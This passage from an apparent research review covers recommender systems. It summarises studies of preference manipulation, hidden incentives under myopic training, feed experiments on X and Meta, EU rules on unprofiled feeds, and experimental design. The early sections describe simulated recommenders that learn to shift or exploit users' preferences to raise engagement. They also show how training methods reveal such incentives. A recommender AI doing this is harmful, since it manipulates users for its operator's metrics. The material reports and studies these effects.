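| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for changing people | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run system got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but its recommendations had no value when judged by users' initial preferences. It had moved users strongly towards one part of the circle. The myopic system moved them in the same direction, though less far. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), an earlier short version of the work, gives this effect as a reason not to rely on myopic training as a remedy.

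The long-run system in the table had no separate model of how preferences change. It learned by trial and error on the simulated users, using only what it had shown each user and what that user had chosen. Carroll and colleagues did build such a model, but its purpose was to predict a recommender's effects before release. They trained it on 7,500 histories of simulated users interacting with other recommenders. Its predictions of how preferences would change under random recommendations were close to what actually happened.

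The model overestimated the long-run system's scores. It estimated a score of 1.28 by initial preferences, when the true score was −0.08, and 2.05 by natural preferences, when the true score was −1.09. It still ranked that system below the one with the penalty, so a company could have used it to tell which of the two was worse, but not how bad the worse one was.

In the table, the penalty reduces engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or by 30%, which leaves it below even the myopic system's. The loss was 14% when Carroll and colleagues trained both versions on the predictive model instead of directly on the simulated users. They write that the penalty slightly reduced engagement, but either loss could matter to a company that earns money from engagement.

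The researchers say they chose a simulated setting in which a system optimizing for the long run would act on its incentive to change people. The simulated users tended to adopt whatever preferences they expected the feed to satisfy, and some preferences were more profitable than others. The simulation shows that reinforcement learning can find and use an opportunity to profit by changing preferences, but it can't show whether real users offer one.

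### Myopic training can fail

Myopic training, which sets δ to zero, does not guarantee that a system will ignore the future. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines an incentive as "present" if some behaviour would improve a system's performance. The incentive is "hidden" if the system would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited training, and "revealed" if it would. A recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks has an incentive to make its users more predictable, and myopic training is a way to keep that incentive hidden.

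To test whether it stays hidden, Krueger and colleagues used a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on this choice and the previous one:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but cooperating earns 1 more in the next. An agent that ignores the future should therefore always defect, and agents with ordinary myopic training almost always did.

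The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a system in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from its current reward, but those that happened to cooperate tended to do better over time, so more of them survived. With large populations, the copies often ended up cooperating.

If a company tests several versions of a myopic recommender for a month and keeps the one with the highest use at the end, it favours versions that have changed users in profitable ways. None of those versions needs to model how users change, because the selection between them rewards the change.

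Q-learning, which estimates the reward from each action, also failed, even without competition between copies. Although it gave no weight to future rewards, it cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The algorithm usually repeated its last choice, so when it cooperated, it had probably also cooperated in the round before and was now receiving the benefit. Its reward estimates wrongly attributed that benefit to the current choice.

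Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Its recommender received each visitor's user type and chose the top article. Seeing an article always increased that user type's interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. At the same level of accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when accuracy was below that.

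The researchers state that they built the changes in users into this simulation. Their result concerns how the training method affects the speed and extent of those changes. After a few hundred steps, only one type of user usually remained. On a real site, too, the average opinion could become more extreme because moderate users had left, even if no individual's opinion had changed.

A possible remedy is to keep moving each copy of the algorithm between separate groups of users, so that it doesn't benefit from changes it has caused. This largely worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

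### A system that exploits people without changing them

The simulated users in Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans’ values and irrationalities*, never change. Each day, a recommender picks one of 1,000 random videos for a user. Every video has five features related to preferences, such as genre, and five tricks, such as cliffhangers. Each user has a number between 0 and 1 for how much she likes each feature and how susceptible she is to each trick. Her chance of watching to the end is

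exp(−D² − T²)

where *D* is the distance between her preferences and the video's features, and *T* is the distance between her susceptibilities and its tricks. To calculate a squared distance, one takes the five differences, squares them and adds them up. A perfect match on everything gives a 100% chance. If each squared distance is 0.1, the chance is exp(−0.2), or 82%.

| How the system chooses | Chance that the user watches to the end |
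|---|---|
| At random (calculated from the formula) | About 23% |
| To maximise viewing, with no knowledge of this user | Under 40% at first |
| To match her preferences only | About 46% |
| To maximise viewing, with full knowledge of her | About 77% |

The systems aiming to maximise viewing always chose the video the user was most likely to watch that day, without regard to later days. Without knowledge of the user, the best choice is a video near the middle of all ten scales. If the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula gives the most central of 1,000 videos about a 38% chance of being watched by the average user, which agrees with the simulation. Showing everyone the best single video adds about 15 percentage points over a random choice, and full knowledge of each user adds another 39. That 39-point gain is by far the largest from profiling in any of these models.

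Much of that gain comes from the formula's assumption that a trick works best when its strength matches the user's susceptibility. Under that assumption, a user with a low susceptibility to cliffhangers is less likely to watch a video that has many. If more cliffhangers always made people more likely to watch, the operator could use as many as possible on everyone without knowing anyone's susceptibility.

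The 46% for the system that serves preferences also follows from the set-up. That system matches preferences almost perfectly but ignores tricks, so its success depends on how well the tricks happen to match the user. With two tricks instead of five in the formula, it would reach roughly 70%. Because preferences and tricks enter the formula in the same way, a system that starts with information only about a user's preferences is exactly as successful as one that starts with information only about her weaknesses, as Gorman and Armstrong point out.

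To measure whether users benefit, the researchers gave each watched video a value of 10 − 100D², compared with zero for doing something else. Tricks aren't part of this formula, so they add nothing to a video's value even when they are the reason it succeeds. The average value was about −2.4 for the system with full knowledge and about +3 for the one that served preferences. But the 10 is arbitrary, and if it were 15, users would benefit from the system with full knowledge too.

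Gorman and Armstrong conclude that giving an algorithm information about people's irrationalities is more dangerous than giving it information about their values. In their model, this is true mainly at the beginning. A system that starts with only a user's preferences harms her the least, but it learns her weaknesses from what she watches, and its results move towards those of the system with full information. A company that withheld data about weaknesses would therefore only delay the harm.

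### Experiments with people

Experiments on real people have tested how much a system needs to know about someone to influence a series of choices. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) launched a contest to find out whether mathematical models of choice could influence people more effectively than general psychological principles. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), who won the contest, report the results in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*.

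Each participant chose between two options 100 times and learned after each choice whether it had earned one cent. Before each choice, an algorithm designed to make the participant prefer one option, the target, decided which options would pay. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each option, so it couldn't make the target pay more often. The organisers recruited 3,521 people and assigned each to one algorithm.

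Some entries were static, meaning they fixed the whole schedule of rewards beforehand and used no information about the participant. Others were dynamic and could react to her choices during the task.

The winning entry was dynamic. It first placed rewards on the target in a regular pattern, such as every second choice, then gradually lengthened the gaps. If the participant tried the other option, the pattern stopped until she returned to the target. The algorithm placed rewards on the other option when she seemed committed to the target and was unlikely to find them. Participants chose the target 69.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

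Shani-Narkiss and colleagues compared two versions of their algorithm with a static schedule, a fixed sequence that was the same for everyone. The published confidence intervals imply that people chose the target about 65% of the time under the static schedule, so it produced about 15 of the 20 percentage points of influence. This comparison only roughly shows how much reacting to each participant adds, because the algorithms also differed in other ways.

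In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used machine learning on the same kind of task. They trained a neural network to imitate the choices of 484 people who had done the task without being steered. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second system, the adversary, to steer this network towards the target, because training on people directly would have taken far too long.

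Finally, the researchers tested the adversary on 157 new people. As each person chose, the first network updated its summary of her choices and rewards, and the adversary used that summary to place the next rewards. Participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the imitation.

| System | What it was based on | What it used about the participant | Choices of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
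| Static schedule | General ideas about how people choose | Nothing | About 65% |
| Contest winner | The idea that people are drawn to patterns | Her choices so far in the task | 69.8% |
| Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary | The choices of 484 other people | Her choices and rewards so far in the task | 70% |

None of these systems used a participant's age, personality or past behaviour outside the task. The two that adapted to each participant had a user model, but it started empty and contained at most 100 choices by the end. Most of their influence came from information about people in general. The contest winners' hand-designed rule was about as effective as the neural networks, though they were tested in different experiments with different participants.

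The effect depended on controlling what participants could find out. They rarely tried the other option and seldom found a reward when they did, so it seemed to produce rewards less often than the target. A recommender has similar control when it chooses which items to show, because users can't discover that they would have liked something they never see.

The algorithms therefore changed participants' choices and their beliefs about the options. Nothing suggests that their preferences changed, since they presumably wanted the money as much at the end as at the beginning. Steering made them slightly worse at getting it. Under the winning algorithm, people who divided their choices fairly evenly earned an average of 28 cents, while the rest averaged 24.6 cents.

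## What happens when a platform's personalised feed is switched on or off?

The algorithms in the reward contest steered people through 100 choices, whereas a social media feed selects thousands of posts for each person. Researchers have studied the combined effect of these posts by changing people's feeds for weeks at a time. They usually compare the personalised feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, sorted by time. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that switching the personalised feed on moved users' political opinions to the right, while switching it off had no measurable effect on them.

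### Seven weeks on X

X, formerly Twitter, has two tabs. "Following" is a chronological feed. "For you" is an algorithmic feed, which adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, hides some from accounts they do, and reorders the rest. In July 2023, Gauthier and colleagues recruited American users through the polling company YouGov who said they used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the tabs and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, until they had completed a second survey. 4,965 people did so. X took no part in the study.

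Before the experiment, 3,759 participants (76%) were using the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 1,206 (24%) were using the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments. About half of the chronological group had to switch the algorithm on, and about half of the algorithmic group had to switch it off. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals, which are roughly the ranges of effects that fit the data.

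| Outcome | Switching on | 95% interval | Switching off | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | 0.03 to 0.25 | −0.06 | .08 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | 0.02 to 0.20 | +0.04 | .15 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.00 | .99 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | 0.03 to 0.21 | +0.01 | .77 |
| All policy and news questions combined | +0.12 | 0.04 to 0.21 | +0.02 | .45 |
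| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | −0.04 to 0.03 | 0.00 | .88 |

(The interval in the last row is calculated from the published p-value.)

An effect of 0.12 standard deviations means that about 55% of the people who switched the algorithm on, rather than 50%, held more conservative views than the average person who stayed on the chronological feed. On individual questions, the share who considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose by 5.5 percentage points (interval 0.8 to 10.2), from about 20% to 25%. The share without a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose by 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0). These intervals are wide because only 1,206 of the nearly 5,000 participants could contribute to this finding.

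Switching the feed on or off did not change which party people identified with or their affective polarisation (how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other). Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties are too rigid to change in a few weeks, while opinions on current events are easier to influence.

The difference between the two results needs a direct test, which the published figures allow. If the feed affected both groups equally, switching the algorithm off should have moved opinions about 0.12 to the left, but they moved 0.02 to the right. The gap of 0.14 has a standard error of about 0.05 (p ≈ .004), so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

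The average effect of the algorithmic feed across both groups, weighted by size, is only about 0.02 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.02. If the researchers hadn't asked which tab people were already using, they would probably have concluded that X's algorithm has no effect on political opinions.

### The accounts people start to follow

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that users follow. The algorithm shows people posts from accounts they have never heard of, and some people follow those accounts. If they later switch to the chronological feed, they still follow those accounts and keep seeing their posts.

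To test this, the researchers collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of the people who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed (a 3.7-point difference, interval 0.5 to 7.0). The increase was clearest for the accounts of conservative political activists, while follows of liberal accounts and news outlets didn't change significantly. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

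A browser extension also recorded what some participants would have seen on the chronological "Following" tab at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts there was 9.0 percentage points higher (interval 2.6 to 15.5) for people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm on than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. This is the most direct evidence that the algorithm affects what people see in a feed it doesn't rank, but only 599 people ran the extension at the end. If about a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed, the comparison used roughly 150 people.

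The mechanism is plausible, but the experiment randomised only which feed people used, and not which accounts they followed. Someone whose opinions moved to the right for another reason might also have followed more conservative accounts. No one in the experiment switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm and back again, and participants answered the final survey while still on their assigned feed. The claim that the algorithm has persistent effects on attitudes therefore rests on a comparison with other people, who had used the algorithm all along.

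The two groups may also have reacted differently because they contained different kinds of people. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often had a college education (63% against 56%) and more often used X for hard news. The difference in reactions remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics. But they couldn't reweight for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control, which might lead someone both to avoid the algorithm and to respond to it differently.

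### Switching the algorithm off at Meta

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram could only test the effect of switching the algorithm off, because nearly everyone was already using it. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

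People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and were less active. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). Each kind made up only about 3% of the ordinary Facebook feed, so the absolute changes were small. The share from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%, so a larger share came from the middle.

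Despite these changes, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarisation, polarisation over issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes. They designed the study to detect effects on affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations, which is small for one experiment. But Boxell and colleagues estimate that affective polarisation in the US rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or roughly 0.03 a year. The study could therefore have missed an effect as large as the average annual rise.

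A companion experiment tested the idea that people become more extreme because Facebook shows them so much content they agree with. Researchers reduced content from like-minded friends, groups and pages by about a third. They found no measurable change in any of the eight attitudes they measured, including ideological extremity and affective polarisation. The experiment changed the part of the feed that depends most obviously on who the user is, since Meta had to predict each participant's politics to decide which posts to rank lower.

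The algorithm also influenced the chronological feeds at Meta. Iyer notes that participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds. The articles those friends reshared were often ones the algorithm had shown them first. Participants who left Facebook or Instagram spent some of the time on TikTok and YouTube, which have their own recommender systems.

Meta's part in the research has attracted criticism because the company helped to shape the questions and methods. Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration as an outside observer, judged the studies to be rigorous and carefully checked, but concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. A study that X had no part in also found no effect when X users switched off the algorithm, which makes it less likely that Meta's involvement explains the null result.

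### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Switching a personalised feed on or off changes many things at once. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed only the political balance of the recommendations. They built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants watched a first video, then chose each next one from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. For some participants, two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched and two took the opposite side. For others, three took the same side and one took the opposite side.

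The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than with balanced recommendations, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. But in three experiments with about 2,500 people each, the slant had hardly any effect on policy opinions. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who began with a conservative video moved 0.05. A fourth experiment gave people a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage instead of letting them choose. Some series became more extreme as they went on and others didn't, but this made little difference to opinions either.

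The first video had a larger effect than the slant in the recommendations. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned moderates to start with a liberal or a conservative video, and this influenced their opinions. In each of the first three experiments, the estimated effect was two or three times the smallest effect that the researchers could reliably detect from the slant. So a video assigned without regard to the individual viewer affected opinions more visibly than a system that kept responding to what the viewer had just watched. The comparison slightly favours the first video, because the two starting videos had opposite messages, while the two recommendation systems differed by only one video in four. The first video also determined which side the later recommendations favoured.

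Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, far longer than in most experiments on persuasion but too short to show what months of slanted recommendations would do. Opinions on gun control are also unusually fixed in the US, although the researchers chose the minimum wage because they expected opinions on it to be easier to change.

### How single posts make people feel

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports users' responses to individual posts, whereas the X and Meta experiments measured general attitudes after weeks of use. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users: the first ten that the platform's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants then rated the tweets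 in a random order without being told which feed each came from.

Political tweets from the algorithmic feed expressed far more anger (0.75 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other side (0.24), and they made readers feel worse about their political opponents (−0.17). Readers reported these reactions seconds after reading a single tweet. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarisation after seven weeks on the same platform, so the feelings may fade quickly, or people may have read too few such tweets to change their general attitude.

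For each tweet, the participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, they preferred the algorithm's selection by only 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed's selection by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. A feed can hold people's attention with political posts they say they'd rather not see. This is one reason more engagement isn't evidence of a change in what people want.

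Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by what that person had said they wanted. In this small pool, re-sorting reduced anger and partisanship, but mainly by removing tweets from the other side, which made the feed more one-sided. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. A feed based on what users say they want would still require a user model.

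A different change to the feed influenced users without predicting their tastes. Gauthier and colleagues describe an independent experiment in which a browser extension moved posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes and partisan hostility up or down in people's X feeds, which affected how they felt about the other party. X still personalised the underlying feed, but the extension chose which posts to move based on their content, so a platform could apply the same rule to everyone.

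### Why the results differ

The X and Meta experiments both found that the algorithm has no detectable effect on affective polarisation, and that switching it off leaves attitudes unchanged over weeks or months. The new finding comes from people on X who switched it on, a group that Guess and colleagues didn't have. Gauthier and colleagues also asked about policy priorities and current events as well as party loyalties, and only opinions on the first two changed.

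The algorithms also differed in how much political content they showed. X's algorithmic feed contained more political posts than its chronological feed, while the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram contained less political content than their chronological ones. Switching to an algorithmic feed therefore can't have the same political effect on every platform.

In the expert reactions to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggested that the shift on X could be a by-product of ranking by engagement. If conservative posts attracted the most reactions in the US in 2023, an algorithm that ranked posts only by reactions would promote them, and in another country it might promote left-wing posts. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already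 favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016. This fits Quattrociocchi's explanation and shows that the slant began before Elon Musk bought the platform, though it doesn't rule out that he increased it.

The lack of an effect on the copy of YouTube is easier to explain. Participants used it for one session, and those who saw balanced recommendations were still choosing from videos on a single issue. On X, switching feeds changed the whole mix of topics and sources for seven weeks.

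### A profile, or a slant that everyone gets?

None of these experiments measures the gain from profiling. The algorithmic and chronological feeds on X differ in much more than whether the system predicts what a particular user will like, as the browser extension's record of the first 100 posts in each feed shows:

| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
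| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Likes on the median post | 40 | 933 |

The algorithmic feed still had nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, though it had two or three more conservative posts in every hundred than the chronological feed. It also had less than half as many posts from news organisations. This was a much bigger change, and may have contributed as much to the shift in opinions as the extra conservative posts did. X could make both changes for all users without a profile of any of them. It could also show everyone the same widely liked posts, which would account for some of the difference in the last row.

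Gauthier and colleagues found an average shift to the right, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the algorithm gave all feeds a common slant. If it had simply shown people more of what they agreed with, and everyone had responded equally, shifts to the left and right would have roughly cancelled out. The content of the feeds gives some support to this interpretation. Conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of political posts in Democrats' feeds, and from 52.4% to 54.2% in those of Republicans and Independents.

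But personalisation could produce the same average shift. Suppose half the users lean left and half lean right, and the algorithm shows each half more posts from its own side. If left-leaning users ignore the extra posts and right-leaning users move 0.24 standard deviations to the right, the average shift is 0.12, the same as if a common slant had moved everyone by 0.12. The data partly fit this explanation too. The effect seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, although the sample was too small for a reliable comparison. For posts by political activists, the algorithm also favoured each group's own side. A common slant and a personalised one may both have contributed.

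Audits examine what a platform shows people, regardless of how they react. Liu and colleagues summarise several audits of YouTube. In one, Brown and colleagues had people log in to their own accounts, start from an assigned video and keep clicking on, say, the second recommendation, so that their tastes couldn't influence which recommendation they chose. The recommendations modestly matched users' politics, but on average they leaned slightly right of centre for all users. This is evidence of a common slant as well as some personalisation. The slant may reflect which political videos exist on YouTube, and the audit didn't test whether it changed anyone's views.

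Other researchers have used automated accounts, which begin with no history and build one by watching videos that the researchers choose. Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 of them and concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme content, though the videos became only slightly more extreme as the accounts followed the recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave automated accounts the browsing histories of real people and found that when an account switched from extremist to moderate videos, its recommendations soon shifted too, which suggests that the user model depends heavily on recent viewing. The recommendations an account receives before it has watched anything are the closest to a feed without a profile, but these audits mainly studied later recommendations.

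The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline. It shows only posts from accounts the user follows, so two people with chronological feeds can see entirely different things. Milli and colleagues point out that the algorithm has already influenced this baseline by suggesting whom to follow and by rewarding certain kinds of posts, which encourages people to write more of them. If so, comparing the two feeds understates the algorithm's total influence. A cleaner test would need a third feed that keeps the algorithm's mix of content but is the same for everyone.

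### The legal right to a feed without profiling

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer an option without profiling for every recommender system they use. Under Article 27, users must be able to choose between the available options directly from the part of the site or app where the ranking appears.

The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in the Netherlands in 2025, arguing that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to avoid the profiled feed. A Dutch court ruled in the group's favour that October, shortly before a national election. According to El Especialito's *Meta acepta cronologías sin algoritmos en Países Bajos*, the court found that the apps indirectly pushed people back to the profiled feed after they had chosen the alternative, and called this a prohibited "dark pattern".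 The ruling required Meta to make the alternative easy to reach and to stop the apps from resetting the user's choice. Meta changed the Dutch apps from 1 January 2026.

El Especialito also reported, citing an announcement by Bits of Freedom, that Meta had dropped most of its appeal and accepted the core of the ruling. But when the appeals court upheld the ruling on 10 March 2026, a Meta spokesperson said the company was confident that it complied with the Act and would challenge the decision in full proceedings, according to CNA's *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*. The ruling covers only users in the Netherlands.

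*Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (26 August 2026) is the most recent account and comes from Bits of Freedom, the winning side. In it, policy adviser Rejo Zenger writes that Meta now seems to be following all the court's orders. The appeals court had doubled the penalty for non-compliance. Checking compliance took months, partly because Meta introduced the changes in stages and often shows different users different versions of an interface. Two months after many people had received the new version, at least 4% still had the old one. Meta has taken the case to the country's highest court, and the two sides still disagree about whether it met the deadlines.

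A platform can comply fully with Article 38 without making the unprofiled feed the default or ordering it chronologically. A list of the day's most popular posts, identical for every user, would comply, and so would a list that favoured one political side.

The number of people who want a chronological feed is uncertain. In a 2023 experiment on X, 24% of participants said they were using the chronological tab before the experiment began. They were active users on a survey panel, in a country where no law required X to offer the choice, so the figure may not apply to Facebook or to Europe. Switching also won't give everyone a more reliable feed. Compared with the personalised feed, the chronological feed had more than twice the share of posts from news organisations on X, but more content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook.

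The X and Meta experiments suggest that when people who have used an algorithmic feed for years switch to a chronological one, what they see changes but their political opinions don't, at least within a few months. A chronological feed might make more difference to people who choose it on the day they join, before an algorithm has shown them accounts to follow. But as the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán told Science Media Centre Spain, the X experiment included only people who already used the platform often, so it can't show how the algorithm affects newcomers.

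## How can a randomised test separate influence from profiling?

Switching someone from one feed to another changes the posts, their order and the use of personal data all at once. Researchers can separate the effects of these changes with a factorial design, which varies each feature independently. In Facebook's 2010 voting experiment, everyone who saw a voting reminder at the top of the site could also see messages in their feed about friends who had voted, so nobody could tell how much each contributed. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes how researchers varied the reminder and the feed messages separately for the 2012 US election.

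### Varying the selection and the label

Suppose a film site has one recommendation slot at the top of its home page. Before a participant arrives, the site picks four films for her: the one its algorithm predicts she will like best, the one it predicts a randomly chosen other user will like best, the most popular film, and a film drawn at random from the catalogue. The site then randomly assigns her one of the four films or an empty slot. If she gets a film, the site also randomises whether it carries the label "recommended for you", which makes nine groups in total.

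The group with the empty slot shows how often people find and watch each film anyway. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, argue for judging recommendations this way, by what they add to what the user would have done without them. Suppose the unlabelled films produce these results:

| How the site picked the film | Watched with the slot empty | Watched when recommended | Effect |
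|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer's own profile | 6% | 16% | 10 points |
| Another user's profile | 2% | 7% | 5 points |
| Popularity | 4% | 12% | 8 points |
| At random | 1% | 4% | 3 points |

When the system chose a film using the profile, 16% of people watched it, compared with 12% when it chose by popularity. People were already 2 percentage points more likely to watch the film that suited them, so only 2 points of the 4-point difference are influence added by profiling.

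The group that sees films meant for other users is there to measure the value of matching films to people. If participants swap recommendations, every film appears equally often in both groups and only the audience changes, so the difference in effect, 5 points here, is the value of matching. This overstates the gain from profiling, because a site without profiles would show everyone a film that works well on average, such as the popular one, rather than films picked for strangers.

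The label is false for popular and random films, so its effect on them measures the influence of claimed personalisation. As with Agudo and Matute's badge, another group should see a neutral label, such as "featured", to test whether the claim of personalisation matters or any label would do. The label might also have a larger effect on films that match the viewer. If only the personalised films were labelled, researchers would mistake the label's effect for the profile's. OkCupid would have made the same mistake if it had not shown some users false match percentages.

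Each participant should stay in one group, because someone who keeps seeing "recommended for you" on random films may stop trusting the label. It would then have less effect on her even when a film does suit her.

### Promoting a film chosen by lottery

To measure steering, the site needs a target that it didn't choose for its appeal. Suppose each participant chooses one film from a page of ten, and a lottery makes one of the ten that person's target. Without promotion, participants would choose their target 10% of the time on average. One group sees no promotion. A second group sees the promotion that works best on average, such as the top position. For a third group, the site uses each person's profile to choose among the top position, a badge and repetition.

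The untargeted effect is the difference between no promotion and the single best promotion, and the gain from profiling is the difference between the single best promotion and the tailored one. These comparisons don't need to be corrected for what people would have watched anyway, because random assignment makes the targets equally attractive in all three groups.

The site has to identify the best promotion in an earlier test on other people. If it tries five promotions and reports the winner's result from the same data, it will probably overstate the effect, because the winner is likely to have come first partly by chance.

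According to *Culling the Herd*, a telecommunications company tested untargeted promotion on paying customers. For 24 weeks from July 2012, the company randomly changed the order of films in a "most popular" menu and the number of likes displayed beside them. During that time, 22,043 users rented films from the menu for $1.30 to $5.20. Because the changes were random, better films didn't automatically get better positions or more likes.

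### What to measure, and when

People's choices while the recommendation is on the page show whether it influenced them. To find out whether it also changed their beliefs, the site can ask how much they expect to like the film and how sure they are. It should ask only a random half of each group, since asking may draw attention to the film.

A few weeks later, every group should get the same page, with new films and no recommendations. If people who saw recommendations for documentaries still choose more documentaries than the others do, the recommendations had a lasting effect, though they may have changed what people know rather than what they like. To reduce differences in knowledge, the site could show everyone trailers and reviews before they choose. If the groups still differ when everyone is well informed, that is better evidence that preferences shifted.

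Finally, the site can tell people how it chose and promoted the film and ask whether they approve. Their answers matter for judging manipulation, since someone may enjoy a film and still object to the false label that led her to it. The site should ask everyone in each group, because the recommendation affects who watches the film, and surveying only viewers would compare different kinds of people.

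### How many people it takes

Researchers usually plan for 80% power at the 5% level. If the true effect is as large as they assume, they then have an 80% chance of getting a p-value below .05. To compare two percentages, *p₁* and *p₂*, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people, where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.842 from the 80% power.

Suppose the best single promotion raises the target's share of choices from 10% to 15%, and tailoring raises it to 16%. Detecting the untargeted effect takes 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05², or about 680 people per group. Detecting the gain from profiling takes 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.1344) / 0.01², or about 20,600. The gain is a fifth as large as the untargeted effect, which alone makes the required sample 25 times as large. The rest of the increase arises because percentages closer to 50% vary more by chance.

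A study with 680 people per group would therefore have a good chance of showing that promotion works, but only about an 8% chance of detecting the gain from profiling. Its 95% interval for the gain would extend 3.8 points either side of the estimate. Even if the estimate equalled the true gain, the interval would range from tailoring reducing the effect by nearly 3 points to tailoring almost doubling the untargeted effect. An estimated gain would have to be at least 3.8 points to be statistically significant, nearly four times the true gain, so the few studies of this size that detect a benefit from profiling will overestimate it.

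Testing how two features combine takes even more people. Researchers would need about 40,000 people in each of four groups to find out whether a label adds 1 percentage point more to personalised films than to popular ones, with percentages around 15%. Spotify's podcast experiment, with 852,937 users, was large enough to test this kind of question, but few academic studies are.

### The MovieLens experiment

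Researchers can use fewer people if they randomise films instead of users. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues did this in *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (2022) on MovieLens, which doesn't show films and makes no money from what people watch.

For each user, the researchers listed the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings. They took the list three films at a time and randomly put one in a control set, one in an exposure-only set and one in a recommendation set. The three sets therefore had 250 films each and suited the user about equally well.

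When users visited the site, at most once a day, they answered a survey about ten films from the exposure-only and recommendation sets. The survey showed each film's title and poster, and asked users who hadn't seen the film how they expected to rate it and how certain they were. They then went to the home page, where eight "top picks" came from the recommendation set. Asking about a film reminds people that it exists, and the exposure-only set measures the effect of that reminder. The experiment ran for about six months.

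In their main results, Aridor and colleagues compare films that appeared in a survey or as a top pick with their neighbours from the original list. They counted viewing both from the ratings people entered and by a stricter measure that required evidence that people had watched the film recently.

| | Ratings | Stricter count |
|---|---|---|
| Control films watched | 1.2% | 1.2% |
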